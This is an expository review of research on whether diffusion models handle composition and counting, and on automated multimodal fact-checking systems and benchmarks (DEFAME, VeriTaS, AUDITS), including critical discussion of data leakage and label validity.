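Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, studied whether image generators can tell such combinations apart. Rohrbach is the senior author. The generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image with the help of a caption. To use one as a classifier, the researchers add known noise to a picture and let the model predict that noise once for each candidate caption. The error for a caption *c* is:

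error(*c*) = average of ‖ added noise − noise predicted with *c* ‖²

The method averages the model's error in removing noise over 30 noise levels and picks the caption with the smallest average error. If a picture shows a parking meter to the left of a teddy bear, the caption with "left of" should help the model remove the noise better than the one with "right of". The method requires no additional training.

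The study compared three versions of Stable Diffusion with five CLIP models on ten benchmarks. The newest version, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-m), did best on position, while CLIP was clearly better at counting:

| Test | SD3-m | CLIP models |
|---|---|---|
| Position (VisMin) | 44% | 8–9% |
| Position (SPEC) | 43% | 28–30% |
| Counting (VisMin) | 26% | 31–65% |
| Counting (SPEC) | 18% | 25–47% |

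VisMin pairs two images with two captions, and a model scores only if it matches both correctly. A model that prefers the same caption for both images scores nothing, which helps explain why CLIP could score below the 25% expected from guessing. CLIP learns to match whole images with whole captions, which often takes only a rough list of the objects. A diffusion model has to predict the noise at every point of the image, so the position of each object matters. Jeong and colleagues suggest that this kind of training makes it harder for a model to rely on shortcuts. That does not explain the poor counting, and they did not test a specific cause for it.

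The lead on position also varies by test. On WhatsUp A, another position test, SD3-m scored only 28%, within CLIP's range of 26–34%. SD3-m is the best of the three versions at generating complex scenes, but it averaged 39% across the benchmarks, while the earlier versions averaged 43%.

### Testing a model on its own images

One possible reason is that the benchmark pictures look unlike anything SD3-m produces. Its images tend to be glossy, with large objects in the centre. To test this, Jeong and colleagues built Self-Bench from images that the three Stable Diffusion versions generated. They kept only the images that all three annotators judged to match the prompt, and added wrong captions by changing a colour, number, object or position.

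| Task | SD3-m on its own images | SD3-m on Stable Diffusion 2.0 images | Best CLIP model on Stable Diffusion 2.0 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 98% | 63% | 99% |
| Colours of two objects | 95% | 53% | 69% |
| Position | 89% | 42% | 42% |
| Counting | 91% | 57% | 95% |

SD3-m's lower scores on the 2.0 images suggest a domain shift, meaning that the test images differ in kind from those a model was trained on. CLIP's high scores for objects and counting show that the 2.0 images were clear enough. The position figures are much less certain because only 19 of the 2.0 images passed the annotators' check, against 113 from SD3-m.

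SD3-m may merely be recognising the prompt that produced each image. Jeong and colleagues argue against this by noting that it does better on images that match their prompts than on the full set, which includes failures. This is only partly convincing, because SD3-m also seems to beat chance on the failures. On position, it chose the original prompt for 72% of all 400 images and 89% of the 113 good ones, which implies about 65% of the rejected ones. Guessing would give 25%. Some rejected images may show the right position and have another fault, but familiarity with the prompt could still account for part of the high score.

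The researchers reduced the effect of the domain shift by giving more weight to useful noise levels. The caption barely affects the prediction when there is very little noise, and the original picture has no effect when there is too much. They learned the weights from 5% of each benchmark and used another 5% for validation. SD3-m's accuracy at matching colours to objects in CLEVR, a set of simple rendered scenes, then rose from 63% to 98%. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 42% on WhatsUp A, but by only about five points on SPEC's counting test. The weighting requires labelled examples from the new domain, which a user may not have.

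### Learning to generate several objects

Diffusion models also struggle to count when they generate images. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), again including Anna Rohrbach, looked for the cause in the training data. They created MOSAIC, a set of rendered scenes of spheres and cubes with controlled colour, number and position. They trained two types of small diffusion model from scratch on 2,000 to 100,000 images and checked the results with separate classifiers.

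The models got colours and positions right more than 90% of the time in simple scenes, even when some colours or positions were much rarer than others in training. Counting up to ten objects was nearly perfect with 2,000 training images, which the models had largely memorised, but collapsed with 10,000 and recovered with 100,000. The collapse also occurred when all numbers were equally common, so rare numbers were not the main problem. Crowding mattered more, since accuracy on colour and position also fell when the researchers added objects, and counting improved greatly when they confined each object to a fixed area.

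A second experiment tested the models on new combinations. The researchers removed some pairs from a ten-by-ten grid, such as blue with three objects, while the models still saw blue and groups of three separately. The more pairs they removed, the worse the models did on the missing ones. Colours were the easiest to recombine and positions the hardest. When the models miscounted, they were usually off by one, but their position errors showed no clear pattern. More data helped, though the models still did worse on the missing pairs than on those they had seen.

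Jeong and colleagues conclude that this is "a fundamental limitation of current diffusion models". This claim goes further than the evidence, since the models trained from scratch had only about 90 million parameters and received category codes instead of sentences in the main experiments. The researchers lacked the resources to train a large model from scratch, so they fine-tuned SD3-m on 1,500 captioned images. Its accuracy on position improved while counting got worse, even though the training loss fell for both. This supports the finding that counting is fragile but does not test whether a large model can recombine what it has learned.

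## Can multimodal models check claims reliably?

A caption is grounded if it matches the picture, but matching the picture doesn't make a claim about the world true. A genuine photograph can come with a false date, place or story that can't be detected from the picture alone. A model has to look for evidence elsewhere, which is the task of automated fact-checking.

The lab's first fact-checking system, InFact, handles only text. It writes ten questions about a claim, searches for answers and bases its verdict on them. According to TU Darmstadt's *Multimodal AI Lab Wins Fact-Checking Challenge* (2024), InFact won an international competition against 20 other teams. Its successor, DEFAME, also accepts claims that include images and can use images as evidence.

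### How DEFAME checks a claim

One of the examples that Braun and colleagues give is a photograph that supposedly shows Robert Fico, Slovakia's prime minister, being dragged into a car after a shooting. DEFAME uses an existing multimodal model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-4o, without further training. It works in six stages and adds its findings to a report, which the model rereads at each stage:

1. The model plans which tools to use. It can search the web, search for images by description, find other pages that contain the same image, or estimate the country where a photograph was taken.
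2. DEFAME runs the searches. For the Fico photograph, it found articles from CNN, Vatican News and Al Jazeera. The location tool wrongly suggested Poland or the Czech Republic.
3. The model summarises the useful results and discards the rest.
4. It reasons about the claim in light of this evidence. The articles confirmed that Fico was shot in Handlová on 15 May 2024 and then moved into a car, and they outweighed the location estimate.
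5. It judges the claim, here as "supported". The other options are "refuted", "misleading" and "not enough information".
6. It justifies the verdict in a short summary with links to its sources.

If the verdict is "not enough information", DEFAME returns to planning, for up to three rounds in total. It used all three rounds on a picture of fish and a net hanging from power lines, supposedly after a traffic accident involving a fishing boat. The searches found nothing, and DEFAME wrongly classified the picture as out of context. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, the picture came from a news video on YouTube. DEFAME could use neither site, because the researchers exclude fact-checking sites to keep the test realistic and YouTube forbids automated access.

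### Results in 2025

Braun and colleagues tested DEFAME on three existing benchmarks and a new one, ClaimReview2024+. These are the accuracies they reported in 2025:

| Benchmark | Claims | Best earlier system | GPT-4o alone | DEFAME with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | Text | 65.6% | 62.1% | 70.5% |
| MOCHEG | Text | 48.6% | 53.7% | 59.2% |
| VERITE | Images with captions | 58.0% | 78.7% | 83.9% |
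| ClaimReview2024+ | Text, about half with images | – | 35.2% | 69.7% |

On VERITE, most of the improvement over earlier systems came from GPT-4o itself. This may partly reflect data leakage, where a model's training data contains test questions or their answers. The claims in the three older benchmarks all predate October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ends, so GPT-4o may have learned the published verdicts.

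ClaimReview2024+ avoids this with 300 claims from fact-checks published after the cutoff. GPT-4o alone scored below the 43% it would have reached by calling every claim refuted. It often answered "not enough information", which was correct for only 21 claims. DEFAME's searches largely made up for the missing knowledge. Its accuracy fell to 59.7% without web search and to 63.3% with only one round of searching.

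The researchers also examined 119 of DEFAME's errors. Most often, it confused similar verdicts such as "refuted" and "misleading". In other cases it missed evidence, reasoned badly or reached a verdict too early. Some of the errors were in the benchmarks. Of 20 VERITE claims that DEFAME seemed to get wrong, three had incorrect labels.

Checking a claim from the VERITE benchmark cost about 13 cents and took four minutes, while a professional may need a working day to debunk a claim and write it up. Even so, Braun and colleagues state that the results do not yet justify real-world use.

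### A benchmark with new claims every quarter

ClaimReview2024+ will suffer from leakage too, once developers train models on newer data. The lab addresses this with VeriTaS, a benchmark that grows by 1,000 claims each quarter. In *VeriTaS* (2026), Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues describe 25,000 claims in 54 languages, dating from 2020 to March 2026, and commit to updating the benchmark until at least the end of 2028. The claims come from 104 fact-checking organisations and include text, images and video. The work won the Best Resource Paper Award at ACL 2026, a major conference on language technology, according to hessian.AI's *Best Paper Awards for hessian.AI Researchers* (2026).

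Software collects published fact-checks, looks for the original posts and rewrites each claim as a self-contained statement. Four language models then read the fact-checkers' article and translate its verdict into scores for separate properties:

| Property | Question |
|---|---|
| Media authenticity | Is the image or video genuine? |
| Media contextualisation | Does the claim put it in the right context? |
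| Veracity | Is the text true? |
| Context coverage | Does the claim include the context needed to avoid misleading people? |
| Integrity | Is the claim acceptable as a whole? |

Each score runs from −1 (clearly not) to 1 (clearly yes), with 0 meaning there is not enough information. Integrity, the main score, is the lowest of the contextualisation, veracity and context coverage scores. Authenticity does not directly affect integrity, since an honest claim can include an AI-generated image that is labelled as one.

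The main measure of performance is the mean squared error for integrity:

error = average of (predicted score − correct score)²

Rating a false claim (−1) as true (1), a full flip, adds 2² = 4 to the total squared error. One flip in 22 otherwise perfect ratings therefore gives a mean squared error of about 0.18. An unsure answer of 0 adds only 1, a quarter as much, and a model that always answered 0 would have an error of about 1. Rothermel and colleagues consider 0.1 a reasonable threshold for acceptable fact-checking, which corresponds to one flip in 40 otherwise perfect ratings.

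### Results on recent claims

On claims from the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was less accurate inside DEFAME's six-stage system than with a simple web search tool. Its error was 0.282 with DEFAME, equivalent to flipping one verdict in 14, and 0.183 with search. Neither error was low enough to meet the threshold.

An earlier test on claims from the last quarter of 2025 showed the same pattern. GPT-5.2 had an error of 0.45 with search and 0.55 inside DEFAME, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro with search, had an error of 0.39. The 2025 comparison on ClaimReview2024+ tested DEFAME against GPT-4o without search, so much of DEFAME's advantage there probably came from having search. VeriTaS also includes videos, which DEFAME was not designed for.

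Rothermel and colleagues measured the effect of search on a sample of claims from every quarter since 2020. These are the errors of models available in early 2026, each from a single run:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.334 | 0.158 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.309 | 0.234 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.525 | 0.265 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.600 | 0.267 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.363 | 0.305 |
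| GPT-5.2 | 0.520 | 0.325 |
| GPT-4o | 0.565 | 0.609 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.735 | 0.641 |

Search improved the results of every model except GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on this sample than on the newest quarter, which suggests that some quarters are harder than others. A lower error on a later quarter therefore does not by itself show that models have improved.

Without search, the models' average error rose from about 0.6 to above 0.8 on claims published after their knowledge cutoffs. The error also rose for claims without images or video, so the growing share of videos does not explain the increase. This is good evidence that older benchmarks overstate how well models handle new claims.

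However, a claim with a recent date may not be new to a model. In *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026), He, Cheng and colleagues collected 901 English claims from the last quarter of 2025, using a method similar to that of VeriTaS. They had six models fact-check each claim from memory, then compared the evidence the models gave with the evidence in the professional article. Depending on the model, 17% to 29% of the claims counted as potentially answerable from memory. One was about an English town cancelling its fireworks for the sake of a walrus, which happened in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028, which a model can reject using his birth year and the minimum age for senators.

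He and colleagues then ran DEFAME with each of the six models. Accuracy was 5 to 11 points higher on claims that the model could potentially answer from memory, although the difference was not statistically significant for two of the models. Only 154 claims were new to all six by every measure. On these, the highest accuracy was 63.6%, lower than the 68.2% that calling every claim refuted would have scored. The researchers therefore prefer Macro-F1, which penalises that strategy by giving each type of verdict equal weight. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest Macro-F1, at 55.9%. The set has only 19 supported claims, so small differences between models mean little, but none of the six came close to checking facts reliably.

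### Can language models write the test?

Language models produce the labels in VeriTaS, and some belong to the same families as the models it tests. The four that assign the scores are GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, with a newer Gemini for the 2026 claims. If they make the same error as a tested model, the benchmark could score that error as correct. The labelling models receive the professional fact-check, whereas the tested models have to find their own evidence, which reduces this risk.

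Language models also write almost half the claims. Fact-checkers mostly examine false or misleading claims, and only about 0.3% of their reviews yield an acceptable claim. To balance the data, GPT and Gemini models write corrected versions of false claims. Other models then check these versions for consistency and natural style.

Rothermel and colleagues' main reply to doubts about the labels is a human check of 204 claims. People read the original fact-checks and scored the claims by the same procedure. Their integrity scores differed from the automatic ones by a mean squared error of only 0.034, and 97.5% fell into the same one of three categories. This supports the translation of professional verdicts into scores, but it has three limits:

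- The pipeline had already removed claims on which the four models strongly disagreed.
- The annotators first discarded ambiguous or badly formed claims, and the researchers dropped some annotations that differed too much from each other.
- Agreement was much weaker on media authenticity, with an error of 0.285 and only 72.8% in the same category.

Models could also recognise the corrected claims by their style and use this as a shortcut. The researchers compared these claims with 147 acceptable claims that needed no correction. GPT-5.2 had a lower error on the corrected claims (0.460 against 0.577), while Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on both (0.270 against 0.264). These results show no sign of a large shortcut for these two models, but Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained on VeriTaS could still learn to recognise the style.

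The researchers also used Gemini instead of GPT to rewrite 689 claims, and the integrity scores barely changed, with an error of 0.0069. This shows that the scores depend little on which of the two models rewrites the claims. But the same four models scored both versions, so the test doesn't show whether other models would assign the same labels.

### Ambiguity

Mark Rothermel, who developed DEFAME with Tobias Braun, gave a talk on AI fact-checking in August 2025. The announcement, *AI Academy I AI-Based Fact-Checking* (2025), lists three open problems: ambiguity, media authenticity and trust in AI-generated verdicts.

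VeriTaS partly addresses the ambiguity of single labels. "Half true", for example, can mean that a photograph is from the wrong event or that a true statement leaves out something important. The separate scores distinguish these cases, and the scale also lets a model express doubt.

However, only 94 of the 25,000 claims in VeriTaS have an integrity score that means "not enough information", partly because the pipeline removes claims on which the labelling models disagree. VeriTaS therefore gives little indication of whether a model can recognise when the evidence is insufficient.

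Some of the remaining ambiguity comes from the definitions. For example, a screenshot of a fabricated image is a genuine screenshot, and an unedited video of a staged scene is a genuine recording. Rothermel and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

### Media authenticity

Authenticity is becoming more important for fact-checking. The share of AI-generated media in VeriTaS had passed 25% by the end of 2025. DEFAME can find earlier copies of an image, but it has no tool for detecting alterations.

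Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues, including Anna Rohrbach, tested detectors that mark the altered part of an image (*Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization*, 2026). They built the AUDITS dataset from 530,640 images, both news photographs and everyday pictures from COCO. They used 11 AI editing techniques to replace, remove or insert objects, and kept some techniques out of the training data.

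The table shows results on news photographs for MMFusion, one of the detectors. The score is the AUROC for telling altered pixels from unaltered ones, where chance is again 50%:

| Training images | Familiar editing techniques | New editing techniques |
|---|---|---|
| News photographs | 96.8% | 73.8% |
| Everyday pictures | 88.6% | 56.5% |

MMFusion did only slightly better than chance when both the source and the techniques were unfamiliar. Nichols and colleagues suggest that detectors learn to treat any unfamiliar kind of image as a sign of editing. This would be a shortcut, like relying on the opening silence in *DeepFake Doctor*. Standard training methods for handling new kinds of data did not help consistently.

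The detectors also did no better on edits that people find obvious, and a user who sees a detector miss an obvious fake has good reason to distrust it. The researchers asked people whether the altered objects looked realistic, then compared detector results on 3,412 images. On news photographs, the detector EVP scored 80.9% for unrealistic edits and 80.7% for realistic ones.

AUDITS measures only part of the problem. Its replacement edits usually swap an object for another of the same kind, such as one cat for another, which would rarely change a picture's message. A fact-checker also needs to know whether an edit is deceptive, because adjusting a photograph's colours may not mislead anyone.

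### Trust in AI-generated verdicts

DEFAME's reports let a reader follow the evidence behind a verdict. In a user study by Braun and colleagues, participants gave 185 ratings of reports on 36 claims, judging how coherent each report was and whether its evidence justified the verdict. They rated DEFAME's reports no more coherent than those GPT-4o produced by reasoning without search, but significantly better at justifying their verdicts. Only 31 of the ratings were for GPT-4o, and all participants had a higher degree.

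The study measured how convincing the reports were, but a convincing report can be wrong. DEFAME once checked a photograph that supposedly showed a club of US Air Force officers' spouses at a lunch on 24 April. It found an article about a different photograph of the club at that event, treated the two as the same, and labelled the claim supported. Its report was clear and linked to a real source. The study did not examine whether readers would catch such a mistake, which is the more important test of trust.

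Benchmarks can at least check whether a system has found the right evidence. The competition that InFact won did this for text claims. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes a similar competition for claims with images, in which a correct verdict counts only if its evidence also scores high enough. VeriTaS scores only the ratings, so a model can get full credit for a lucky guess or an answer memorized in training.
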